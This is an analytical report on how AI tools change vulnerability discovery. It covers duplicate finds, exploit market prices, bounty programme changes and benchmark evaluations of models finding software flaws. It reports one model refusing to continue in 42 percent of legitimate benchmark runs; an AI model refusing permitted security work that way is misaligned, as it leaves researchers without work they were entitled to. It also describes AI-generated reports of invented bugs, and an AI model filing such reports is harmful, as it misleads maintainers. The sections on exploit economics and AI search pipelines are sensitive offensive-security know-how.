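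In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. That month, Tarreau wrote a rule for the kernel documentation requiring anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as already public. According to the kernel's *Security bugs* page, this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

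Other projects have had similar trouble. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described an endless flood of AI-assisted reports to the projects he works on, and was tempted to stop keeping such flaws secret while fixes are being prepared. Clemens Lang replied on the same mailing list (Openwall, 2026) that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within that secrecy period. Coopersmith (2026), under the same title, added that the maintainers of several programs for internet domain names seemed to agree with Stanley.

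These people see the reports first-hand, and their accounts agree, but none of them gives a rediscovery rate. We would also expect more duplicates from the volume alone. Reports to the kernel list rose about twentyfold. If everyone searched at random, duplicates would rise with the number of possible pairs of reports, which grows with the square of the volume, or about four hundredfold. One duplicate a year would become slightly more than one a day, even if AI tools were no more alike than people are.

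The timing is harder to explain this way. If a flaw stays unfixed for four weeks after it becomes findable, two people who each find it at a random time in that period would do so on the same day only about one time in 28. If same-day finds are as common as the kernel's maintainers report, the finders probably share something, such as a tool, a newly released model or an interest in the same new code.

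It is less clear whether different models find the same flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer, also in the mailing-list discussion, assumed that any model will give similar answers to similar questions. Torvalds blamed duplicate finds on people using the same tools, while Tarreau wrote that the tools were "possibly slightly" different. A proper test would give several models the same code and compare their lists of confirmed flaws. For bounty programmes, Chromium's 18 duplicates per 100 original reports would serve as a baseline, because the count ended in September 2022 and the ratio had been fairly stable each year. A count for 2026 would have to exclude repeat reports from one person or one automated system, as Herr and colleagues learned to do.

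To learn how often AI finds flaws that attackers already hold, someone would have to compare a private stock like BUSBY's with the flaws that AI has since made public. Even a good count of AI duplicates would not measure that overlap.

### Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a large part of what attackers could use, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one can soon find another. Ablon and Bogart cite two well-known security experts who disagreed about which is true. Dan Geer argued in 2014 that vulnerabilities are sparse enough for the US government to buy up most of those on sale. Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote *Taking Stock*, thought they were plentiful.

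Overlap between finders can help to settle this. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and eight appear on both lists. The second team has found 8 percent of the first team's flaws. If it searched independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, it has probably found about 8 percent of all the flaws there are, so the program contains about

$$\frac{100 \times 80}{8} = 1{,}000$$

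Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and teams share tools. Both increase the overlap between teams' findings, so the formula underestimates the total number of flaws. A high duplicate rate is therefore poor evidence that a program is nearly free of vulnerabilities. A low rate is also ambiguous, because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, it may mean either that flaws are dense or that they are few and very hard to find.

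Atefi and colleagues' results could reconcile the two views. Discoveries cluster in the first days and then continue slowly for a long time, which suggests that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find and that others may stay hidden for years. BUSBY's losses were high in the first year and lower afterwards, which fits this explanation.

The kernel reports also fit this. Thousands of people had worked on that code for decades, and AI tools still found enough flaws to produce several correct reports a day. Flaws were therefore not sparse, but many people kept finding the same ones, which suggests that those tools could find only a limited number. Fixing those flaws would make the next search with the same tools less productive. A better model might then find flaws that the older ones had missed, which would start the cycle again.

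### The effect of a higher hazard

Nobody has measured how much AI has raised the hazard for privately held flaws, so the best available approach is to calculate the effects of different increases. The table does this using the constant-hazard model. The last column shows how many exploits a team would have to replace each year to keep ten working.

| Hazard per year | Mean lifetime | Public within 90 days | Public within a year | Replacements a year |
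|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 (BUSBY) | 6.9 years | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.29 (doubled) | 3.4 years | 6.9% | 25% | 2.9 |
| 0.58 (quadrupled) | 1.7 years | 13% | 44% | 5.8 |

These losses are probably too low for new flaws, because BUSBY's first-year hazard was 0.23. At that hazard, 21 percent of new flaws would become public within a year. The share would rise to 37 percent if the hazard doubled and 61 percent if it quadrupled. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. About four in five stayed secret that long in BUSBY's time, and about two in five would if the hazard quadrupled.

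A higher hazard mainly affects those who store exploits. At BUSBY's output of about 2.5 exploits per researcher per year, keeping ten in stock would take more than half of one researcher's time at the old hazard and more than two researchers at four times that hazard, unless AI also helps them write replacements faster. An attacker who uses an exploit as soon as it is ready would be affected little, because even with the first-year hazard quadrupled, the chance of losing a flaw during BUSBY's median development time of 22 days is only about 5 percent.

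However, AI is unlikely to raise the hazard equally for all flaws. For flaws that several people find on the same day, quadrupling it is far too small an increase. Suppose public AI tools can find 30 percent of an attacker's flaws within weeks and have no effect on the rest. About 40 percent of the attacker's flaws would then become public within a year, nearly as many as if the hazard quadrupled for every flaw. But the mean lifetime would fall only to 4.8 years, because the other 70 percent would last as long as before. An attacker could also run the same public tools on a program first and keep only the flaws they miss.

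## Reading exploit prices as a measure of difficulty

Buyers have put prices on many targets for which nobody has published a development time, but price is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It also depends on how long the exploit will last, who else has it and how badly the buyer wants to get in. If a broker offers $7 million for an iPhone exploit and a seller asks $30,000 for one that opens a company's firewall, the iPhone exploit isn't necessarily more than 200 times as hard to build. Many published prices are also only offers, which nobody may ever have accepted.

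### What each buyer pays for

Software vendors pay bounties for reports of flaws, which usually don't need to include a working exploit. Brokers want exploits that work reliably and stay secret, because they resell them to governments and spyware companies. Brokers don't tell the vendor about the flaw, and ForkLog attributes their much higher prices to that exclusivity. Governments usually bid the most, but criminals buy exploits too. According to CPO Magazine, the US National Security Agency has warned that some of the biggest ransomware groups in Russia can afford zero-days.

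In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) blames most of the confusion about prices on people treating four products as one. The four are a defect, a primitive (a building block for an exploit, such as control over part of a program's memory), a chain of several primitives, and access to a target.

Google's rewards for Chrome rise steeply from a single flaw to a full chain. Since October 2026, a memory-corruption flaw has earned a base reward of $2,000, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). If the reporter can control what the flaw writes to memory, the reward can reach $20,000. A full chain, which breaks through every layer of the browser's protection, earns up to $250,000. A chain may need only three vulnerabilities, which would earn $6,000 as separate reports at the base rate. Most of the $250,000 therefore pays for making them work together.

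### Published prices

For their 2017 study, Ablon and Bogart asked people in the trade what exploits sold for. Governments usually paid $50,000 to $100,000, and sometimes as much as $300,000. Complete iPhone exploits rarely reached $1 million. On the criminal market, an exploit for Flash, then a common browser plug-in, sold for $30,000 to $50,000. Bounty platforms paid an average of $300 to $650 per vulnerability.

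Including failed searches, the labour behind an exploit probably cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so many government sales would have done little more than cover it. A typical sale looks very profitable against the minimum labour cost of about $30,000, but that figure leaves out failed searches. Price may therefore have been a fair guide to the work involved in ordinary exploits at that time.

Brokers' offers for phone exploits have since risen far above those levels. The broker Zerodium used to offer at most $2.5 million. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, raised its offers for iPhone and Android exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, citing high demand (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, now offers up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits.

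These prices are maximum offers, and partly advertising. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that developers and brokers commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them. One firm said it charged three to five times as much as Zerodium's public list, a claim that may itself be exaggerated. Public lists can also be too low. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive said that rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them.

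Asking prices on criminal forums are even less reliable. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an April listing that offered a complete iPhone attack for $17,000. Crowdfense might have paid 400 times as much for a real one. The listing was probably a fraud, or described something far less capable.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability, and puts leaked documents and government disclosures well above offers and listings. But most of its well-documented examples aren't prices for a single exploit. In three of them, the customer was buying what Ellis calls access: the spyware company Hacking Team invoiced Sudan for €960,000, Mexico paid another spyware company, NSO, a total of $61 million, and the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into one iPhone after the San Bernardino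 shooting.

Bounties are easier to trust once a vendor has paid them. Google paid $250,000 in 2025 for a single flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, according to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*. In 2026 it paid the security firm XBOW the same amount for a full chain of three flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*. The largest Android bounties are still offers. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a new maximum of $1.5 million for an attack on the Pixel security chip that needs no action by the phone's owner and survives a restart.

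| Target | Buyer or seller | Price | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Crowdfense, 2026 | Up to $7 million | Offer | ForkLog |
| Android phone | Crowdfense, 2026 | Up to $5 million | Offer | ForkLog |
| iPhone or Android phone | Operation Zero, 2023 | $200,000 to $20 million | Offer | Paganini |
| Pixel security chip | Google, 2026 | Up to $1.5 million | Maximum bounty | SecurityWeek |
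| Android, five flaws in one chain | Google, 2022 | $605,000 | Bounty paid | ForkLog |
| Chrome, full chain of three flaws | Google, 2026 | $250,000 | Bounty paid | The Hacker News |
| Chrome, one sandbox escape | Google, 2025 | $250,000 | Bounty paid | Risky Bulletin |
| Chrome, five flaws in one chain | Google, 2026 | $117,000 | Bounties paid | Calif |
| Chrome, one memory-corruption flaw | Google, October 2026 | $2,000 | Base bounty | Gangwar |
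| Fortinet firewall software | Forum seller | $30,000 | Asking price | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| iPhone, complete attack | Forum seller, 2026 | $17,000 | Asking price | Positive Technologies |

The low price for firewall software fits a wider pattern. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveys brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. It notes that Crowdfense pays much less for exploits for edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet, than for other exploits. State-sponsored attackers do use such exploits, so a lack of demand probably doesn't explain the low prices. Price may well roughly reflect difficulty here.

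### What goes into a price

A seller can't stay in business for long at prices below cost, including the cost of failed attempts. A buyer won't pay more than the exploit is worth to them. The price can fall anywhere between these limits, and moves towards the seller's cost only if enough others could supply something similar.

For the most valuable targets, the gap between the limits can be very large. Google Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9 took about 18 weeks of work, or roughly $72,000 of labour at 2017 rates. Crowdfense's top offer for Android is $5 million, about 70 times as much. At the same rates, that would pay one person for nearly 24 years. Failed attempts could explain the difference only if about one such project in 70 succeeded. Including the work needed to defeat the protections missing from the Pixel would still leave the offer at more than 40 times the labour cost. A broker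 may also demand an exploit that works on more models and survives a restart, but most of the gap probably exists because few teams can do this work and governments have large budgets.

The Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations, is a modified version of Firefox. Someone familiar with the trade told Ablon and Bogart that governments paid about a hundred times as much for Tor Browser exploits as vendors paid for Firefox vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart had also heard that government and criminal buyers generally paid about ten times as much as vendors, largely because a full exploit takes extra work. That leaves another factor of ten, which is more likely due to governments' interest in Tor users than to any difference in the code.

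| Part of the price | What raises it | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | More working days, higher salaries | Lower |
| Failed attempts | Searches that find nothing, exploits that never work | Cheaper attempts, but more finds that duplicate someone else's |
| Expected lifetime | Flaws that few others could find | Lower in software that many people search with AI |
| Exclusivity | Confidence that nobody else has the exploit | Lower, because others may find the same flaw |
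| Scarcity | Few capable teams, strong mitigations | Lower if more teams can compete, higher if vendors fix flaws faster |
| Legal risk | The chance of prosecution | Probably little change |

Buyers were never guaranteed exclusive use of an exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups had used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay from the New York security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) writes that buyers also usually can't inspect an exploit before they pay, so they have to trust the seller about what it does and who else has it.

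Nobody has measured how much legal risk adds to exploit prices. People who sell to criminals are more likely to be prosecuted and should want more money, yet the prices Ablon and Bogart heard were lower for criminal buyers than for governments. Any premium for legal risk was too small to offset governments' willingness to pay more.

### Valuing the same exploit under two hazards

Suppose an intelligence agency would pay $100,000 for each year of exclusive use of an exploit. Its value also depends on the hazard, the yearly rate at which outsiders make such flaws public. Ignoring interest, the expected value is

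$$V = \frac{v}{h + c}$$

where $v$ is the value of a year's use, $h$ is the hazard, and $c$ is the yearly rate at which the exploit stops working for other reasons, such as the vendor rewriting the code. BUSBY's hazard was 0.145. If nothing else ever stopped the exploit, it would be worth $100,000 / 0.145, or about $690,000. At four times the hazard, it would be worth $172,000.

But most exploits do stop working for other reasons, and some buyers need one only for a single operation. The table's second row assumes, for illustration, that code changes end exploits at a rate of 0.3 a year. The third row is for an agency that needs access for one year. Like the first row, it leaves out code changes, and it uses $V = v(1 - e^{-h})/h$.

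| Buyer's situation | Hazard 0.145 | Hazard 0.58 | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the exploit until the flaw becomes public | $690,000 | $172,000 | 75% |
| Same, but code changes may end it first | $225,000 | $114,000 | 49% |
| Needs it for one year only | $93,000 | $76,000 | 18% |

Building the exploit takes the same work in all six cases, but the most a buyer should pay ranges from $76,000 to $690,000. If AI quadrupled the hazard, prices could fall by between a fifth and three quarters without exploits becoming easier to build.

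Prices might not fall that far, because the value is only an upper limit on the price. If the agency had been paying $70,000, the exploit would still be worth buying in every case. Sellers may even benefit from some losses. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, so that customers would buy new ones.

D'Antoine thinks shorter lifetimes are already changing the market. She calls an exploit a "half-day" if it is technically a zero-day but attacks software that AI models search so heavily that buyers must assume the exploit won't last. She expects half-days to keep some value but go through sudden gluts and shortages. Some customers may also believe that AI will let them build their own exploits. Monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*,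 which supports her concern about lifetimes. But d'Antoine gives no prices from before and after the change, so her essay is better evidence of what sellers worry about than of what buyers now pay.

### How bounty programmes responded to AI

Bounties are the only exploit-related prices that visibly changed in 2026 because of AI. By March, the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). That spring, Google cut the base reward for memory-safety flaws in Chrome to $500. Researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen by 90%. Google also began phasing out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for reports showing how a flaw gives control, again because of a surge in AI-driven submissions.

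Other rewards rose or stayed the same. Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and said it was prioritizing flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It kept the $250,000 reward for a full Chrome chain. It also expected its total payments to rise even though a single report might earn less, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. TechRadar reported that Google had already paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025. That averages about $23,000 each.

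The cut doesn't reliably measure how much easier it had become to find a flaw in Chrome, because the reports had also become less useful to Google. Finding flaws probably had become easier, given how many reports Google received. But Google's own AI tools were searching the same code, and it fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. A vendor gains little from a report of a flaw it would soon have found itself. Google said it wanted outsiders to find what its own tools were missing, and to send reports that its automated systems could process.

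In October, Google reversed part of the cut. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the change as a shift towards complex memory-safety flaws. The base reward quadrupled to $2,000, and Google brought back a $2,000 bonus for people who build new fuzzers for Chrome. The increase doesn't seem to reflect greater difficulty, because the evidence suggests that flaws became easier to find over the summer. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports a test in which the AI charges for finding one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine fell from $43 in July to about $4 in September. Xint already knew the flaw was there, so those figures leave out the cost of searching code that contains no flaws.

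Some programmes stopped taking reports altogether.

| Programme | Change in 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new reports in spring | An influx of AI-assisted research |
| GitHub | Split into a public and a private scheme in July | A flood of AI-generated reports |
| Google's open-source programme | Paused reports about its products in October | A surge of automated reports, many of them invalid |

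SecurityWeek reported the first of these, and *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported the second. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) covers Google's pause and describes reviewers overwhelmed by invalid submissions. Google had warned about this in March, when it was receiving reports of bugs that AI had invented, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

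These closures are weak evidence of how difficult exploits are to build. AI makes it easy to write a plausible report of a bug that doesn't exist, but an engineer still has to check it. Such reports can overwhelm a programme even if AI hasn't found a single new flaw. To distinguish a rise in false reports from a rise in real discoveries, a programme would need to publish how many valid, non-duplicate reports it received before and after AI tools became common.

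### Prices as an indicator of AI's effect

XBOW's Chrome chain gives a rare chance to compare an exploit's price with the cost of developing it. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models a team of four needed six to nine months to develop a full chain. At Ablon and Bogart's salary and overheads, those 24 to 36 person-months would have cost $420,000 to $630,000, which is more than a $250,000 reward would have covered.

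In August 2026, Dolan-Gavitt and a set of AI agents built the winning chain in six days. XBOW counted about $40,000 in AI charges, and six days of one researcher's time adds about $5,000. The real cost was higher, because XBOW had been working towards this since January and had spent two months on an earlier chain. It also had to prepare spare parts for the chain, and needed one because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW sells AI security testing, so it has a reason to make the contrast look large. But the price stayed at $250,000, so even if the true cost was $150,000, a project that once lost money had become profitable.

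When a reward is fixed in advance, the number of successful claims is better evidence of difficulty than the amount. XBOW received the first $250,000 award for a full chain under the rules Google introduced in April 2026. If ten teams received the same award in the following year, that would be good evidence that building a chain had become easier, provided Google hadn't made the rules more generous. Publicity could also attract more teams, so it would help to know how many tried and failed.

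Brokers' prices change for too many reasons to be a reliable measure of labour costs. Cheaper labour should lower the price of an ordinary exploit, where many teams compete and the price is close to cost. It should have much less effect on the price of a $5 million phone exploit until more teams can build one. Better mitigations can push prices up. SecurityWeek gives them as one reason for Operation Zero's high offers, since an attacker now tends to need several flaws to take over a phone. Demand can also raise prices, and both were doing so well before AI could do much of the work. Prices in 2026 might therefore stay steady despite a large fall in labour costs, or fall only because buyers expect exploits to stop working sooner.

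Exploits for N-days would be a better test. The flaw is already public, so secrecy and the chance of rediscovery should have little effect on the price, and labour should account for more of it. A useful record would list actual sales of reliable exploits for similar N-days over several years. It would include how soon after the fix each sale took place, because the number of unpatched victims falls with time.

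## Measuring how much AI speeds up finding vulnerabilities

Before AI, finding a flaw for a new zero-day usually took a skilled person weeks. A company with enough money can now have a thousand copies of a model search at once. It also has to pay for the copies that find nothing, so the time or cost of one successful copy is a poor guide to the time or cost of the whole search.

### How an AI search works

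*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source software for vulnerabilities in early 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test its guesses. Each run ended with either a bug report and a proof of concept, or the answer that there was no bug.

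Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file to concentrate on, because if a thousand copies start in the same place, many will find the same bug. The model first scored the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the copies worked through them from the highest score down. Another copy then read each report and discarded those about real but unimportant bugs. Hired security experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

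The search is practical because a computer can do much of the checking. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, shows immediately whether a proof of concept works. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic had earlier sent to Mozilla, found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. But AddressSanitizer can't detect other kinds of flaw, such as a photo-sharing site letting one user open another user's albums, because nothing crashes. Many of the published results for AI search are for memory errors in languages such as C, and they may not apply to other flaws.

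### The cost of finding one flaw

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw.

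As with human searches, the expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $20 a run and one success in a thousand, that is $20,000. A single success is weak evidence about that chance, however. The true chance could plausibly be anywhere from one in 180 to one in 40,000, which gives an expected cost between about $3,600 and $800,000. (The calculation also treats the runs as interchangeable, although each concentrated on a different file.)

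The cost per finding is much lower. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, each finding cost $330 to $560. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that fuzzers had missed for years. Carlini and colleagues think that flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit.

At Ablon and Bogart's daily rate, a month of human searching costs about $17,000, nearly as much as the $20,000 spent on the thousand OpenBSD runs. The runs produced several dozen findings, compared with one a month for human searchers, which would make AI search 30 to 50 times cheaper per finding if the findings were equivalent. But the human teams were looking for flaws they could build an exploit on, and the worst OpenBSD flaw only crashes a machine, so the runs may have found nothing those teams would have counted. The $20,000 also excludes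 the salaries of the people who set up the search and reviewed the results.

The hired experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98 percent. This suggests the model's ratings may help people decide which reports to read first. But Anthropic sent the experts its most serious findings, so the model had probably rated most of the 198 as high or critical. If the model mistakenly rated a serious flaw as minor, the experts may never have seen it.

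### Better models or more spending

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 organisations that used the model. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

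Epoch AI asks whether a better model caused the rise or whether these organisations spent more on searching. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. If the organisations searched four times as much in May as in 2025, an older model could have produced the same increase, provided the extra searching found vulnerabilities at the same rate.

Separating the two causes requires giving an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues did something close to this with about a thousand open-source projects. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases and a somewhat more serious one in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those two categories, two to four times as many as either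 older model, depending on whether the older models' two figures overlap.

The gain per run is therefore large enough to explain most or all of the rise at the 21 organisations, but a plausible increase in spending could explain just as much. The gain per dollar is less certain, because Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use as Opus 4.6.

The Firefox comparison is less controlled. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The ratio is only about 2.4 if all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported from Opus 4.6 are counted. Neither ratio accounts for the money or staff time spent on each search.

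Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. These advantages could matter more than they seem to, because they save human reviewers time.

### A test with a fixed budget

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on budgets, but only for models older than Mythos Preview. Its benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, contains 920 known flaws from 139 open-source projects. The model receives an old version of the code, typically over 600,000 lines, with no hint about the flaw. It has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and write a fix that doesn't break the program. Each attempt could cost up to $10 and last up to 90 minutes, except where noted in the table.

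| Model | Triggered any flaw | Also fixed it | Fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

Both causes clearly matter here. On the same budget, OpenAI's newer model triggered a flaw more than twice as often as its older one. Anthropic's newer model improved from 25 to 40 percent, and removing the cost limit raised it to 66 percent. (The older models attempted only 615 of the tasks, so comparisons between generations are approximate.)

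A model that failed a task usually failed it again when rerun, making similar mistakes. Giving a fresh run a summary of what had gone wrong raised the success rate by five to seven percentage points. An attacker therefore can't treat a thousand identical runs as a thousand independent chances, and the expected-cost calculation will underestimate the cost when failures have a common cause.

Finding the flaw was the hardest part for the models. When Shi and colleagues gave the three newer models a proof of concept and the details of the crash, the models wrote a working fix in 83 to 87 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a rise in scores on the older CyberGym benchmark from under 20 percent to over 85 percent in less than two years. High CyberGym scores are weaker evidence about search, because the benchmark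 mostly tests the trigger stage. According to Epoch AI, it gives the model a description of the flaw and asks for an input that causes the crash.

The last column of the table counts only attempts that fixed the flaw on record. GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in 66 percent of tasks, but the recorded one in only 22 percent, so a benchmark that accepted only the recorded flaw would have missed two thirds of the model's successes. The 66 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker looking for any way into a system, while the 22 percent figure is relevant to someone who already holds a secret flaw and wants to know how likely a model is to find it.

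Search is still harder on current software than these figures suggest. Every project contained at least one flaw, and the old code probably contained others that people have since fixed. At $10 an attempt, GPT-5.4 cost at most $15 for each task in which it triggered a flaw. Mythos Preview's findings in OpenBSD cost at least 20 times as much.

### What one scan of curl shows

curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned it in May. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who leads the project, spent several hours on them with the security team and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other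 bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than those tools had. Epoch AI suggests that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events make the single find harder to interpret. A later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 more, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. So curl still had flaws in May, and the scan had missed at least 17 that other people, many of them probably using AI, later found. A scan on the scale of the OpenBSD search might have found more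 of them, so this result is weak evidence about what the model could do with a larger budget.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

A stronger claim against Mythos Preview is that small, cheap models can find the same flaws. The security company AISLE tested this on one of Anthropic's best-known examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight small models recognised it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

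AISLE gave the models a large head start by isolating the one faulty function and explaining what it did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this is different from finding a flaw in a whole program. Fort also wrote that the tests did not show the models finding flaws unaided.

The "eight out of eight" result is uninformative without the models' false alarm rates. In a follow-up test, AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed, three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is faulty, and a model raises a false alarm on two thirds of the good ones. It will flag the faulty function along with about 6,700 others, so someone without the head start would still have to search most of the program. False alarm rates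 on ordinary code are probably lower, because a freshly fixed function looks a lot like a faulty one.

AISLE then built a simple tool that scans a whole codebase with small models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests without being told where to look, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that small models can find real flaws when software organises the search and filters the results. To show that small models are as good as Mythos Preview, AISLE would need to compare confirmed findings, false alarms and total costs on the same code. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if buyers believe the model matters less than the system.

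### Newer models and flaws that don't cause crashes

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on 13 Android apps that people still use and maintain. The researchers wrote 495 automatic checks of rules that each app should enforce. For example, only the home-automation app Home Assistant should be able to report where its owner's phone is, because the phone's arrival can unlock the front door. A check can therefore catch a previously unknown flaw, even one that doesn't cause a crash.

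Each model had two two-hour attempts at each task. Without source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol broke a rule in seven of the 13 apps when it could install a malicious app on the same phone. It succeeded against two of 12 when it had to attack from outside with an ordinary user's account. Building and running the benchmark exposed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had confirmed 12.

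The newer models found only slightly more flaws than the older ones. Across all the settings, GPT-5.6-Sol found 14 distinct flaws and its predecessor GPT-5.5 found 13. Anthropic's Opus 5 found ten, one more than Opus 4.8, but it refused to continue in 42 percent of its runs, so its score probably understates what it could do. In Xint's test on Chrome, the cost of finding one known flaw fell about tenfold between July and September. That suggests much faster progress, but a lower cost doesn't necessarily mean that a model will find more flaws in two hours.

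Zhang and colleagues also provide a small test of whether different models find the same flaws. Five models found 19 flaws between them. On average, nearly three of the five models found each flaw, and four flaws were found by all five. Each run could submit only one attack, which may have pushed the models towards the easiest flaws and increased the overlap. Even so, if one of these models can find a flaw, another probably can too.

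### From finding to fixing

A finding helps defenders only after someone has checked it, reported it and fixed the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
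| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed one candidate in six, and maintainers had fixed one in eight of those reported to them. In May the firms had reviewed 1,752 of 23,019 candidates, according to Techzine, and they have since reviewed roughly 800 to 900 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take about three years, even if the models found nothing more. The wait should be shorter for serious flaws, because Anthropic gives them priority and the model had rated only about a quarter of the candidates in May as high or critical.

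In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity judges the project by how many of its findings have been fixed. Of the 7,349 findings listed individually in Anthropic's public ledger, Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates to its total but marked only 15 more findings as fixed.

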